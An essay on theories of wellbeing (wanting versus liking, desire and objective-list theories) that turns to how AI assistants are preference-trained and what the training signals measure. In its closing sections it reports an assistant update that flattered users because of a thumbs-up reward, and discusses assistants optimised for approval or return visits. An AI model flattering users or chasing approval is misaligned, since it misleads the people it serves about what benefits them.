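People may not notice what they want. In one experiment, cocaine users could press one button for a very low dose of cocaine or another for salt water. They felt nothing from either and said both were placebos, but they pressed the cocaine button more. Robinson and Berridge interpret this as wanting without conscious desire or pleasure. Alternatively, the drug may have had a slight pleasant effect that the users failed to notice, since liking might be unconscious too.

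Robinson and Berridge are reviewing their own theory. Other researchers explain addiction by relief from withdrawal, habit or poor self-control, and Robinson and Berridge accept that all of these can play a part. Which explanation is right matters little for the question of whether people benefit from what they pursue, because taking a drug out of habit, or to stop feeling ill, is no better evidence that people pursue what they enjoy.

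### Checking social media

In *A reward and incentive-sensitization perspective on compulsive use of social networking sites*, Ihssen and Wadsley (2020) looked for the same split in behaviour that involves no drug. They surveyed 358 young adults, mostly students at Durham University, and asked 240 of them both how strong their urges to use social media were and how much they enjoyed using it. The table shows how closely these answers correlated with what the participants said about their use. "Problematic use" means use that resembled an addiction, for example because participants had given up other activities for it.

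| | Wanting | Liking |
|---|---|---|
| **Time spent per day** | 0.35 | 0.14 |
| **How often they checked** | 0.57 | 0.02 |
| **Problematic use** | 0.63 | −0.04 |

On these figures, we can infer almost nothing about how much someone enjoys social media from how often she checks it. Time spent is slightly more informative. In a later study, *The roles of implicit approach motivation and explicit reward*, liking predicted time spent better than wanting did, although together they explained only about 7% of the variation. *The Predictive Utility of Reward-Based Motives* also found that time spent and frequency of checking were associated with distinctly different motives. A company that treats the two as interchangeable measures of how much people value its product is probably making a mistake.

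### Whether the human studies measure two things

In rats, researchers can measure liking by the animal's face and wanting by its progress down a corridor. The two are harder to separate in surveys of people, because someone who says she has an urge to use social media may partly mean that she enjoys it. Critics have raised this objection to self-reported wanting in general. In the Durham surveys, wanting and liking correlated at only 0.22, so participants do seem to have distinguished between them. In the later study the correlation was 0.38.

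Another problem with the Durham surveys is that urges are close to being a symptom of problematic use. A student who reports overwhelming urges already meets much of the standard for a high addiction score, which could account for part of the 0.63. Ihssen and Wadsley acknowledge that their data are correlational and that self-reports can be biased.

In the manuscript *Does social media use show established neurocognitive signatures of addiction?*, Gunschera, Mehrhof and colleagues (2026) studied people's choices rather than asking about their urges. Participants repeatedly chose whether to make an effort in return for time on TikTok. The researchers varied the effort and the reward, and used a statistical model to estimate each person's general readiness to accept such offers. They treated this readiness as wanting, and separately asked participants how much they enjoyed the app.

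In the first experiment, 95 people worked to earn time on both TikTok and Netflix. They enjoyed TikTok less than Netflix but showed no clear difference in how much they wanted each. The second experiment compared 122 people who said they felt addicted to TikTok with 113 who said they didn't. The self-described addicts liked TikTok more than the others did but did not want it more. Incentive-sensitization theory predicts neither result.

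This is a better design than a survey, but the evidence against extra wanting is weak. The data from the first experiment were only about three times as likely if wanting for the two services was equal as if it differed, and the comparison between self-described addicts and others was even less informative. Netflix may also provoke considerable wanting. Gunschera and colleagues did not test how people respond to cues, which are central to the theory. Still, their results are a good reason not to describe heavy social-media use as a dopamine addiction. *Testing dopaminergic markers of problematic social media use using neuromelanin-sensitive MRI* (2026), a brain-imaging study, also recommends looking beyond changes in dopamine.

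Gunschera and colleagues also had people work for a version of TikTok without colour or sound. Participants liked it much less, by nearly one standard deviation, but their general willingness to work for it did not detectably change. Whatever the reason, their willingness to work was a poor guide to their enjoyment, as it was when they worked for TikTok and Netflix, and this can happen even when an app isn't addictive.

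Another criticism is that wanting and liking usually go together in ordinary life. *Emotion, Motivation, Reasoning, and How Their Brain Systems Are Related* argues that wanting normally follows how rewarding a thing is, and that the exceptions often involve artificial interference with dopamine or an illness such as addiction. This is a fair description of the most dramatic experiments, some of which used a laser to stimulate the amygdala. Outside the laboratory, people who want a second helping usually want it because they enjoyed the first.

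But wanting and liking do separate slightly in healthy people. *“Wanting” versus “needing” related value* cites studies in which cues for M&Ms led people who had eaten their fill to eat more of them. Berridge also describes thirsty volunteers who saw angry faces too briefly to notice them. They poured less of a drink, drank less and offered to pay less for it than volunteers who had seen neutral faces, but reported the same mood.

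### Wanting and considered desire

The everyday word "want" can refer to a pull towards something or to a conscious goal. Berridge and his colleagues put "wanting" in quotation marks when they mean the pull, which they call incentive salience. *Neurobiological underpinnings of reward anticipation and outcome evaluation in gambling disorder* explains that the quotation marks are there because this kind of wanting need not involve a conscious goal. An ordinary desire has a goal that the person can state, such as finishing a degree or seeing more of her brother, and considered desires are of this kind. A smoker who sincerely wants to quit has a considered desire to stop, but he also has a pull towards a cigarette when someone lights up beside him.

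Berridge and Aldridge make the distinction in economic terms, following Daniel Kahneman and colleagues in separating four kinds of utility, or value. *Predicted* utility is how good a person expects something to be, *experienced* utility is how good it is when it comes, *remembered* utility is how good it seems afterwards, and *decision* utility is the value the person's choice reveals. Incentive salience is a form of decision utility. The lecturer who overrates tenure predicts too high a utility. A drug user may accurately predict that he won't enjoy the next dose, remember that he didn't enjoy the last one, and take it anyway.

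So better forecasts would help the lecturer but might not help the drug user. Watching the drug user's choices more closely would not help an observer either. Some theorists argue that addicts simply choose to take drugs, since they can sometimes resist and they respond to incentives. Robinson and Berridge agree that addicts choose, but say that excessive wanting "distorts the mechanisms of choice and carries choice with it".

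None of this counts much against Reiss's list, because his questionnaire records something close to considered desires. Someone who agrees that honour guides her behaviour is not reacting to a cue for honour. The urges people reported in Würzburg are closer to wanting, though people could report only the urges they noticed.

The findings matter most for anyone who infers what people want from clicks, return visits and repeated use. People often do these things without thinking, when cues are present, and the data don't show whether they were glad afterwards. An assistant that someone opens twenty times a day may be extremely useful to them, or they may have come to check it the way the Durham students checked social media.

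Unreliable rewards could make this worse. Rats are more attracted to a cue that comes before food half the time than to one that always does. If people respond to notifications the same way, a developer could get more clicks by making notifications a less reliable sign of something worth reading. This is a conjecture from experiments on rats, and testing it would require trials of assistants and AI companions. But a developer who looked only at clicks couldn't detect the problem.

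### Why liking is not enough either

The liking in these experiments is a reaction to a taste that lasts a few seconds. This is not enough to conclude that a developer should ignore wanting and measure liking, though that conclusion would suit a hedonist. Nguyen, Naffziger and Berridge (2021), in *Positive Affect*, call the positive feeling that rewards produce an important contributor to wellbeing, which allows for others.

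People can also like things that seriously harm them. The drinkers who developed alcohol use disorder still enjoyed alcohol, and would have given good ratings if asked about each drink. The self-described TikTok addicts would also have given the app better ratings than people who could easily stop using it.

A person who enjoys things normally may still be doing badly because she wants too little. The rats without dopamine liked sugar as much as other rats did, but would have starved with a bowl of it beside them. Berridge notes that many patients with schizophrenia, and possibly some with major depression, report normal pleasure from ice cream and other treats while having them, but attach little value to any reward.

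A hedonist can explain why these patients are badly off, since someone who pursues very little will miss most of the pleasures she could have had. But this explanation depends on how much pleasure her life contains as a whole, which is hard to judge from how much she enjoyed her last ice cream or her last conversation with an assistant.

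## Philosophical objections to treating satisfied desire as a person's good

A philosopher who holds that a person's good is the satisfaction of her desires can dismiss the evidence about moods and the brain as irrelevant. Philosophers therefore test the theory against imagined cases, often strange ones. In ordinary life, most people who have friends and interesting work also want them, so every theory implies that their lives are going well. Heathwood (2020) points out in *An Opinionated Guide to “What Makes Someone’s Life Go Best”* that it is hard to see how we could choose between the theories without imagined cases.

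### What exactly the theory claims

Heathwood's *Desire-Fulfillment Theory* sets out the simplest form of the theory: getting what we want is good in itself for us, not getting it is bad in itself for us, and nothing else is good or bad in itself for us. Stronger desires count for more. A desire is fulfilled once the desired thing happens, even if the person never finds out. Like Reiss, most defenders count only desires for ends, so snow in the mountains does no good to a woman who wanted it only for a skiing trip she has had to cancel.

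Parfit (1984), in *What Makes Someone's Life Go Best*, calls a desire theory summative if it measures how well a whole life goes by giving each fulfilled desire a positive number for its strength and each frustrated desire a negative one, then adding them up. If a woman fulfills a desire of strength 6 to see her brother but not a desire of strength 2 to win a race, her total is 6 − 2 = 4. A theorist can instead ask which whole life the person would most like to lead. The two methods can give different answers, since someone may prefer a life in which she satisfies fewer desires.

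On the simple theory, revenge is good in itself for anyone who wants it for its own sake, while autonomy, competence and relatedness benefit only people who want them or something they bring about.

### A stranger's recovery

Parfit imagines meeting a stranger who seems to have a fatal disease. He feels sorry for the stranger and strongly wants him to be cured. The stranger later recovers, but Parfit never sees him again or learns of the recovery. If satisfying any of a person's desires benefits that person, the recovery makes Parfit's own life go better, which he finds implausible.

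Parfit considers a version of the desire theory that counts only desires about one's own life, and tests it on a father in exile who can get no news of his children. If an avalanche kills one of them, Parfit says this isn't bad for the father, because his wish for the child to live is not about his own life. But if the children's lives go wrong because of mistakes he made in raising them, his own life has gone worse, even if he never knows it, because he strongly wanted to be a good parent and failed. Parfit thinks this is true even if the failure shows only after the father's death.

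This version excludes too much. Many sports fans want their team to win as much as they want anything for themselves, and Heathwood finds it hard to believe that a victory does them no good just because it isn't about them. He suggests instead that a fulfilled desire benefits someone only if they are aware that it has been fulfilled. Fans who see their team win are then better off, and Parfit gains nothing from the stranger's recovery unless he hears of it. But by the same rule, a woman who would hate her husband to have an affair is not harmed by one she never discovers. Some desire theorists find this so hard to accept that they would rather say the stranger's recovery does benefit Parfit.

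The case refutes the simple theory for anyone who shares Parfit's reaction, but several restricted theories survive it, and each faces a difficult case of its own.

Parfit's restriction would exclude much of what Reiss's catalogue lists under idealism and family, namely desires for justice for strangers and for relatives to fare well. Parents in the American survey of choices most wanted their children to be healthy, and the restriction would exclude much of that desire too. Heathwood's restriction would keep both entries, but only for results the person learns about.

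### An addictive drug

In Parfit's other famous case, he tells someone who believes a summative theory that he will improve her life by injecting her with an addictive drug. She will wake every morning with an extremely strong desire for another injection, and he will supply all she needs. Neither the desire nor the injection is pleasant or painful, but the desire would become very painful if she left it unsatisfied for an hour.

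If an addict's morning desire for the drug has a strength of 8 and her regret at being an addict has a strength of 3, each day adds 8 − 3 = 5 points. By this count she is 1,825 points better off after a year, but Parfit thinks she is no better off.

A defender might ignore any desire that the person would rather not have. Parfit objects that someone in agony desperately wants it to stop, but would also rather not have that desire, since she has it only because she is suffering. If we ignored the desire, we would have to say that her pain isn't bad for her. He prefers to count only *global* desires, which are about one's whole life or a part of it considered as a whole. The addict's global preference is not to be addicted, and she has already taken her morning cravings into account in forming it.

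But animals and some people with mental disabilities may have no global desires, and their lives can still go well or badly. Heathwood adds that global desires can be unreasonable. A severe religious upbringing may leave someone wishing she didn't enjoy certain innocent pleasures, and it isn't obvious that her wish should outweigh the pleasures.

Heathwood also questions the case itself, because he finds it hard to imagine that someone could crave an injection, go on wanting it while it happens, and get no pleasure from it. If she does enjoy it, and the drug is free and harmless, then Parfit has done much the same as a friend who introduces her to morning coffee. This is a good reply for drugs that people enjoy, but a weaker one for drugs that people pursue without apparent pleasure, as in the experiment where cocaine users worked for a dose they couldn't feel.

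Counting only global desires would exclude many of the urges that people reported in Würzburg but keep the goals those urges conflicted with. Whether an entry on Reiss's list counted would depend on the person. For example, getting even would benefit a man who is proud of his vindictiveness but not one who is ashamed of it.

### Counting only what attracts us

Another way to deal with joyless addiction does not require the addict to have views about her life as a whole. Heathwood (2019), in *Which Desires Are Relevant to Well-Being?*, distinguishes two senses of "want". In the behavioural sense, people want whatever they are disposed to try to get. In the attraction sense, they want only what appeals to them, which they tend to view with enthusiasm or pleasure. In an example he borrows from the philosopher Justin Gosling, a man longs for a country walk but goes to comfort a depressed acquaintance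 instead. Because he chose the visit freely, he must have wanted it more in the behavioural sense, though he didn't want it at all in the attraction sense.

Heathwood proposes that only attraction counts towards wellbeing, and applies this to four cases.

| Case | If whatever people choose counts | If only attraction counts |
|---|---|---|
| **An addict takes Parfit's drug without enthusiasm** | She benefits every morning | She gains nothing |
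| **Someone craves the last slice of pizza but gives it to a friend** | Giving it away was best for her | She made a small sacrifice |
| **A smoker resists intense cravings for a month** | He had a good month | He had a bad month, for the sake of later ones |
| **A museum visitor hears talk of being eaten by a dinosaur and wants not to be** | She gains a great deal, since few things matter more to her | She gains nothing, since the danger is too remote to trouble her |

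The right-hand column is more believable in every row. The pizza example matters most, because a theory on which people always do best by getting what they choose implies that self-sacrifice is impossible.

A critic could object that a being without feelings might still have aims, and that achieving one, such as winning at chess, would be good for it. Heathwood disagrees. He compares such a being to Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, and says that winning could be good for the being only in the loose sense in which sunshine is good for plants.

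Cravings are a greater difficulty. Heathwood treats the smoker's craving as real attraction, but suggests that the addict may only be disposed to take the drug. In *Desire-Fulfillment Theory* he links attraction to what Berridge calls liking, and treats what Berridge calls wanting as merely behavioural. But the cues that trigger wanting make things attractive, and people seldom feel indifferent to what they crave. A smoker who is strongly drawn to cigarettes he no longer enjoys doesn't fit either description well. If being drawn to them is enough for real attraction, the theory again counts desires whose satisfaction brings no pleasure, and if it isn't, the theory moves much closer to hedonism.

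On this theory, honour and idealism benefit people who embrace them but not people who do their duty reluctantly. Acceptance, the desire to avoid rejection, matters to the good of someone who dreads rejection but not of someone who never thinks about it. Reiss's questionnaire only partly measures attraction, because it mixes enjoyment with importance. The picture-story tests may come closer to measuring what Heathwood means.

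### Ill-informed and self-destructive desires

People can be wholeheartedly attracted to something that will harm them, such as a food they don't know they are allergic to. Heathwood replies that eating the food is good in itself for them but bad overall. *The problem of defective desires* (Heathwood, 2005) uses similar replies to defend the desire theory of well-being against objections based on many supposedly defective desires, including irrational and artificially aroused ones.

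This is enough to deal with allergies, but it works less well for an example in *How Theories of Well-Being Can Help Us Help*, a person with anorexia who wants above all to be thin. Starvation will frustrate her other desires, but they may have become so weak that they hardly count against the dominant one. The defender can also count the desires she would have if she recovered, which might span decades. That usually gives the right answer, but it depends on how likely recovery is, and most people would say that starving is bad for her however likely she is to recover.

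The theory runs into a contradiction if someone hates herself so much that she wants *only* to be badly off. If she is badly off, she has everything she wants, so she isn't badly off. If she isn't badly off, her only desire is frustrated, so she is badly off. Real people who hate themselves want other things too, so the contradiction is more a problem for the theory's logic than for its use.

### What people would want if they knew more

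Many desire theorists respond to mistaken desires by changing which desires count. Loeb (1995) finds two ideas behind this move, that a person's good must have some connection with what motivates her and that motives based on full information are better than motives based on ignorance. Together, they suggest that her good is whatever she would want if fully informed.

Richard Brandt's version relies on "cognitive psychotherapy", in which a person repeatedly and vividly brings the relevant facts to mind and sees which of her desires survive. Velleman (1988), in *Brandt's Definition of "Good"*, discusses Brandt's example of a Harvard professor with an offer from Los Angeles, who should ask himself whether he would prefer the new post after this treatment.

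James Griffin favoured an informed-desire theory but saw a problem with the simplest kind. A fully informed Griffin might love caviar, but the actual Griffin had never acquired the taste, so giving him caviar would not benefit him. Peter Railton answers by asking what the informed person would want for his actual self. On his account, as Zhuang (2025) explains in *An Objection to Railton’s Full-Information Analysis of Non-Moral Value*, a thing is good for someone if a fully rational and informed version of that person would want the actual person to desire it.

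Railton (1986), in *Moral Realism*, gives the example of Lonnie, a homesick traveller with an upset stomach who craves a glass of milk. Lonnie doesn't realise that he is dehydrated and that milk will make him worse. A better-informed Lonnie would want his actual self to want clear fluids. Railton thus gets from a mistaken craving to something that any list of needs would include, without assuming that health is good for people whether they want it or not.

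But an informed self may not want what is good for the actual person. Heathwood points out that an informed Griffin might be so disgusted by the actual Griffin's ignorance and poor taste that he wishes him ill. The theorist could stipulate that the informed self wants only what is good for the actual person, but that would make the definition circular, because it would define a person's good as what someone who wants that person's good would want.

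*Full Information Accounts of the Good* (Rosati, 1995) and *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being* (Sobel, 1994) make the deeper objection that nobody could be fully informed in the way the theory requires. Suppose a woman is choosing between staying in the strict religious village where she grew up and becoming a trader in a large city. Her informed self would have to know firsthand what each life is like. But part of living the villager's life is never having known any other, and someone who vividly remembers the trading floor can't pray as the villager does.

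A defender might have the informed self forget each life before trying the next, then regain all her memories at the end. But the person who then compares the two lives is neither the villager nor the trader. How she judges the remembered prayers will depend on her temperament by then, which the theory doesn't specify. Sobel, quoted in Murphy (1999), writes that the limitations the theory removes "play a fundamental role in shaping our capacity to value" as we do. Rosati also asks why the wishes of someone so altered should have any authority over the actual woman.

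These objections seriously weaken the claim that a person's good *consists in* what she would want if she knew everything, but they count much less against giving people relevant facts. A doctor can tell Lonnie that he is dehydrated and ask what he wants now, without Lonnie first having to live every possible life.

More information also may not remove the desires that made people doubt the theory. John Rawls imagined a man who aims to count the blades of grass on various lawns. Parfit adds that the man knows he could make great progress in applied mathematics and still prefers the grass. Another of Parfit's characters most wants to cause as much pain as he can without anyone finding out. Neither man is mistaken about the facts. Henry Sidgwick responded to the general problem by saying that a person's good is what he would want if his desires were in harmony with reason. But this assumes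 that some things are worth wanting and others aren't, which a pure desire theorist denies.

*Quirky Desires and Well-Being* (Bruckner, 2016) argues that counting blades of grass benefits a man who wants to do it, provided he can describe it in a way that helps others see its appeal. This is easier to believe if he talks about lawns as a birdwatcher talks about birds. The same claim about a sadist is much harder to believe, although Heathwood notes that a desire theorist can condemn the sadist's life on moral grounds while allowing that it goes well *for him*.

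We can't say in advance which desires on Reiss's list people would lose if they were fully informed. Some people might care less about status if they knew how little pleasure it would give them. But a man can know that revenge will bring him no peace and want it anyway, so vengeance may stay on the list. Zinc would count as good for the child who has never heard of it if an informed version of her would want her to have it. Relatedness would be good for the careerist only if an informed version of her would want it for her, which nobody can observe.

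### Desires shrunk by deprivation

Jon Elster's *Sour Grapes* (1983) takes its title from the fable of a fox who can't reach some grapes and decides that they are sour. Elster called desires that form in this way adaptive preferences. He distinguished the fox's change of mind, which happens without his noticing, from a deliberate effort to want less. Amartya Sen observed that people in lasting hardship, such as landless labourers and dominated housewives, often learn to be glad of small mercies and to want only what they might realistically get. Martha Nussbaum, in *Women and Human Development* (2000), describes Jayamma, a woman who carried bricks at a kiln in the Indian state of Kerala. Only men there could move on to better-paid work, but Jayamma didn't complain because she thought that was how things were.

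The simple theory seems to imply that people like her are doing well if they want little and get it. Heathwood grants that the theory may be unable to explain what is wrong with their situation.

Harriet Baber replies that people who put up with bad conditions do not necessarily prefer them. If Jayamma would have accepted a promotion, she did want something better, and a desire theorist can agree that she was badly off because she lacked it. This reply applies to anyone who has stopped asking for something better but would still accept it.

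It doesn't work for someone who would turn the offer down. For her, the theorist can use a rule that Parfit defends with an example about choosing between a party and an evening at home with *King Lear*. He might be glad of either choice, so to find out which evening is better for him, we should compare how glad he would be at the party with how glad he would be at home. In the same way, we can compare the contented woman who never learned to read with the woman she would have been if she had gone to school. If the educated woman would have had stronger desires and satisfied most of them, her life is better.

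However, the same rule favours changing people's desires to suit their situation. Heathwood imagines a billionaire who offers you a new city, new friends and a new career, none of which appeals to you, along with a pill that will gradually make you want all of them. If you accept, you will satisfy far more desires than you do now. Heathwood would refuse, and doesn't think refusing is irrational, but he accepts that the new life would be better for him. He would presumably have to accept the same about a pill that reconciled Jayamma to the kiln, if her life after taking it would satisfy more of her desires than any other life open to her.

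Anyone who rejects that conclusion has to explain which adaptations are harmful, since some are plainly good. A runner who loses the use of her legs and comes to love painting hasn't fooled herself as the fox did. Elster judges an adaptation by how the desire changed, while Nussbaum compares what the person has learned to do without against a list of things that everyone should be able to do and be. Her test gives clearer answers than Elster's, but it relies on something close to an objective list.

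People's desires adapt to their circumstances, which is a strong reason not to conclude that a woman would gain nothing from education or from running her own affairs just because she scores low for curiosity or independence. Doyal and Gough's list is a better safeguard against this mistake than Deci and Ryan's need for autonomy, because a woman who willingly lives a very narrow life can still meet that need.

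### Goods that leave a person cold

Adaptive preferences push many people towards objective-list theory, which holds that some things are good for a person whether or not she wants them. This theory has an equally serious problem. In a passage that Heathwood quotes, Railton writes that what is valuable for a person must connect with what he would find at least somewhat compelling or attractive, and that to suppose otherwise would be "an intolerably alienated conception of someone's good".

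Parfit asks whether having knowledge, reasoning well and being aware of true beauty are good for a person who enjoys none of them and has no wish at all for them to continue. Many people say they are not. A desire theorist can also explain that friendship and knowledge look like universal goods because nearly everyone wants them.

Objective-list theorists can reply that the objection covers fewer cases than it seems to. Being friends with someone partly consists in caring about them, so a person who is left cold by everybody lacks friendship altogether, rather than having it without enjoying it. Railton's principle also concerns what a person would find attractive if she were rational and aware, so the careerist's present indifference to company doesn't settle whether friendship would be good for her.

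Railton's objection applies to a person who has a supposed good, understands it and still feels nothing, not to someone who is indifferent only before she has it. The employees with a weak achievement motive got some absorption and pleasure from feeling competent at work, so the objection does not apply to them. Similarly, if the careerist made a friend and was glad of it, no one could accuse Deci and Ryan of imposing an alien good on her. But if a person remains indifferent, objective-list theorists seem to have no reply except to insist that she benefits, and few people will find this convincing.

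Critics also call objective lists arbitrary. Parfit's example includes moral goodness, rational activity, developing one's abilities, being a good parent, knowledge and the awareness of true beauty, but nothing in it explains why these belong together or why play is missing. Theorists who appeal to human nature have an answer. Others can reply that every theory of wellbeing leaves something unexplained, and that a hedonist can't say why pleasure is good either. Heathwood, who rejects objective lists, accepts that such claims may be so basic that we shouldn't expect many direct arguments for them. A theory with one unexplained good is still simpler than a theory with six, but simplicity is a poor reason to accept it if it is wrong about the sadist.

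The charge of elitism has some force against Parfit's list, which counts taking aesthetic pleasure in what is actually ugly as bad for a person, because a cultivated few would probably decide what is ugly. But this is a reason to drop that entry, not to give up lists, since friendship and parenthood are open to people without refined taste. Parfit's list also counts manipulation and the loss of liberty or dignity as bad, so forcing the good things on people would harm them by the list's own standard. Informed-desire theories are open to the charge of elitism too, since the expert self they appeal to may despise a person's actual taste in food.

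Objective-list theory fits ordinary thinking better than desire theory in one respect. Desire theorists hold that being deceived is bad for us because we don't want it, while objective-list theorists hold that we don't want it because it is bad for us. A couple deciding whether to have children usually ask whether it would be a good life, not just how much they want it.

An objective list like Parfit's would include curiosity, family and perhaps honour from Reiss's sixteen desires, but not vengeance. It would probably leave out status and power too, except as means to something else. A need on the list would count toward a person's good even if people didn't care about it. If Railton is right, though, it would not count for anyone who could never come to care about it. This condition is unlikely to exclude autonomy in Deci and Ryan's sense, which consists in acting in ways one endorses. It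 is more likely to exclude competence, since a person can be highly effective at work she finds pointless.

### Goods that are both worthwhile and welcome

Parfit ended by suggesting that each side had seen half of the truth. He thought the value of a whole need not be the sum of the values of its parts, so hedonists are mistaken to conclude that all the value is in the enjoyment just because knowledge without enjoyment seems worthless. What is good for a person may be to have knowledge, to love and be loved, and to be aware of beauty, *while strongly wanting* these things. Philosophers now call this a hybrid theory.

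In Parfit's view, a thing's being worthwhile and the person's welcoming it are both necessary for her good, and neither is enough alone. This is easiest to picture as multiplication instead of addition. Each thing gets a score from 0 to 10 for how worthwhile it is and another for how much she welcomes it. A friendship that scores 8 and 5 is worth 40 to her, but one she doesn't welcome at all is worth 8 × 0 = 0. If revenge is worthless, then revenge she fully welcomes is worth 0 × 10 = 0. Parfit gives no numbers, and he allows that one half without the other might have a little value.

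The hybrid theory gives believable answers about the drug, the sadist and the person who is bored by her own knowledge. But it still needs a list of worthwhile things, so it is open to the charge of arbitrariness again. And if counting grass is worthless, the man who counts it gets no benefit from a life that delights him. This may be one reason Heathwood doubts that hybrid theories do full justice to Railton's principle. They guarantee that nothing benefits a person unless she cares about it, but they can also imply that everything she cares about is worthless.

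*How Theories of Well-Being Can Help Us Help* tries to avoid this by starting from people's values instead of a separate list of goods. In this account, to value something is to be motivated and emotionally moved by it in a fairly stable way, and to regard it as relevant to how one's life is going. A person does well to the extent that she fulfils values that suit her emotionally and that she can realise together. The person with anorexia is then mistaken by her own standards, because pursuing thinness as she does destroys her health and threatens everything else she values. But people whose few values fit together, such as the grass-counter or a contented woman who never went to school, may have no such conflict, and for them the theory gives much the same answer as an ordinary desire theory.

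On a hybrid theory, satisfying a desire in Reiss's catalogue benefits a person only if the desire's object is worth having, which rules out vengeance but not curiosity. Meeting a need benefits someone only if they welcome it. The careerist would gain little or nothing from a friendship she merely tolerated, but might gain a great deal from one she came to enjoy. A friend who wanted to do her good would have reason to invite her to dinner, and reason to stop if, after a fair trial, she still didn't want to come.

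## What AI assistants are trained to satisfy

The people who train an AI assistant shape its replies largely with judgements that somebody makes within a minute or so of reading them. They seldom learn how a reply affected the user months later. A friend who invites the careerist to dinner, by contrast, can see over several months whether she comes to enjoy company.

### How preference training works

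A developer starts with a language model, a program that has learned from an enormous amount of text to predict what comes next. At this stage it continues documents rather than answering questions. To turn it into an assistant, most developers rely heavily on preference training. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale (2026), in *What Do People Actually Want From AI?*, outline the usual version, which has the technical name "reinforcement learning from human feedback":

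1. The model writes two replies to the same request, and a rater picks the better one.
2. The developer trains a second model, the reward model, to predict the raters' choices by giving every reply a score.
3. The assistant writes new replies, the reward model scores them, and the developer adjusts the assistant so that high-scoring replies become more likely.

The scores in the second step usually come from a simple formula. If replies A and B have scores *r*(A) and *r*(B), then

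probability that a rater picks A = 1 / (1 + *e*^−(*r*(A) − *r*(B)))

Raters are equally likely to pick either of two replies with equal scores. If reply A scores 1 point higher than reply B, the chance that a rater picks A is 73%, and a 2-point lead raises it to 88%. The computer searches for the scores that best fit the choices raters made.

Suppose a man tells an assistant that he shouted at his sister, and asks whether he was wrong. One reply says that anybody would have lost patience. Another says that his anger was understandable but he should ring her. If 60 raters out of 100 pick the first reply, it ends up with a score about 0.4 higher. The score doesn't show why they picked it, or whether the 60 had a slight preference and the other 40 a strong one. In the third step, the assistant moves towards whatever scores higher, so a 60–40 split among raters can become a much more lopsided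 split in the replies that users see. (Developers usually penalise the assistant for moving too far from where it started, which limits the effect.)

Some variants skip the reward model and adjust the assistant directly from the choices. In another variant, Constitutional AI, a model does much of the comparing, using a short list of written principles.

### What each signal records

Raters' choices are not the only signal available. Users can click a thumbs-up or thumbs-down button, and the developer can see who comes back.

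| Signal | Who gives it | What it mostly records |
|---|---|---|
| **Choice between replies** | A rater, usually about somebody else's request | Which reply looks better, given the developer's instructions |
| **Thumbs up** | A user who bothers to click | Approval of a reply the user has just read |
| **Return visit** | A user, often without thinking about it | Usefulness, habit or the pull of a cue |

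A rater's choice only partly reflects what the rater desires, because raters follow instructions. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale note that OpenAI asked the raters for InstructGPT, an early assistant, to consider whether replies were helpful, honest and harmless, then merged their feedback into a single score. A developer could tell raters to favour the reply that tells the man to ring his sister. But the raters would be guessing what is good for him, since they know nothing about his family and will never hear what happened.

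A thumbs-up comes from the user and is closer to what psychologists call liking. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update that had made ChatGPT flatter people excessively. The company later said the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which had probably weakened the signals that kept flattery in check. Return visits are closer to wanting, though many people return to an assistant simply because it is useful.

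None of these signals is a list of what people desire, because they concern replies, which people nearly always want as a means to something else. A woman who asks for help with a cover letter wants a job, but she clicks thumbs up when she reads the letter, weeks before the employer decides. If the letter reads beautifully but puts the employer off, the developer has still recorded a success, even though she didn't get what she wanted. So a developer who trains on approval isn't following desire-satisfaction theory either.

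The signals also don't measure benefit, for much the same reason. Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, accept that preference training works well when people can judge success immediately, as with a clear explanation or a program that runs. They argue that it fails when people ask about relationships, hard decisions and long-term goals, where the reply someone wants to hear often differs from the one that would serve them best.

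### What people say they want from AI

Developers could ask people what they want from an AI model. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale analysed answers from 1,500 people in 75 countries, who had each written a few sentences about how a model should always behave. The researchers sorted the answers using a list of values adapted from a standard list in psychology.

| Value | Share who asked for it |
|---|---|
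| **Truthfulness** | 49% |
| **Helpfulness and friendliness** | 23% |
| **Usefulness** | 22% |
| **Politeness** | 22% |
| **Keeping people safe** | 21% |
| **Being easy to understand** | 19% |
| **Prudence, such as admitting uncertainty** | 18% |
| **Adapting to the user or the situation** | 12% |

Truthfulness was the only value that more than a quarter of people mentioned, and those who did meant different things by it. Some wanted claims with sources, some wanted the consensus of experts, and others wanted to be told things even if they were unpopular or politically incorrect. An assistant would struggle to satisfy all of them with the same answer about vaccines.

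People also disagreed about whether an assistant should seem human. Of the 229 people who raised this, 57% wanted it to and 33% didn't. Some asked for warmth and empathy even though they said they knew it would be false. Of all respondents, 18% objected to an assistant that tries to influence its users or takes sides. Many attached conditions that a choice between two replies can't express, such as no abusive language unless the user asks for it.

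Nobody asked for belonging, self-respect, inner harmony or meaning in life. The question was about how the AI should behave, so this doesn't show that people don't want these things from an assistant, let alone from life. The answers were also short, about 40 words on average, so they show what came to mind first. Sorting them took judgement, and two people who coded the same sample agreed only moderately (0.49 on an index where 1 is perfect agreement).

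Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale suggest that models still make things up, even though people want the truth, because current training fails to identify what people prefer. That may be part of the reason, but a developer can know that people want accurate answers and still be unable to build a model that always gives them.

### What the developers say they aim at

AI companies have long said they aim to make assistants helpful, honest and harmless. That phrase is vague enough to fit almost any theory of wellbeing, but their more recent documents are more specific.

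Anthropic's January 2026 constitution for its Claude models distinguishes what a person asks for from the goal behind the request. Someone who asks for one bug to be fixed probably wants the whole program to work. The constitution also tells Claude to respect people's right to make decisions about their own lives, and to give weight to their long-term flourishing as well as their immediate interests. Under the constitution, reliance on Claude is acceptable if the person would endorse it on reflection. Someone who asks for a piece of code may not want to learn programming, so Claude can write it for them, but someone who has said they want to learn needs a different kind of help.

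OpenAI's Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave, likewise tells them to look for the intention behind a request. If a request seems to conflict with the user's broader goals, the model should say so briefly and then respect the user's decision. The document also rules out flattery. In October 2025, OpenAI added a section telling models to support people's ties to the rest of the world rather than encourage isolation or emotional dependence.

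Both documents go beyond immediate requests, but neither adopts a list of needs. Their main test is closer to considered desire, meaning what a person would want given everything else they want. Benefit comes in separately, when Anthropic mentions flourishing and OpenAI mentions isolation. Both companies say that a person who has thought about it and still wants something bad for them usually gets to decide, but neither spells out how much weight their long-term wellbeing should have.

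These are statements of intent, and a model trained partly on approval may not behave as intended. Studies of what assistants do and what happens to the people who use them are better evidence.

### Flattery that people prefer

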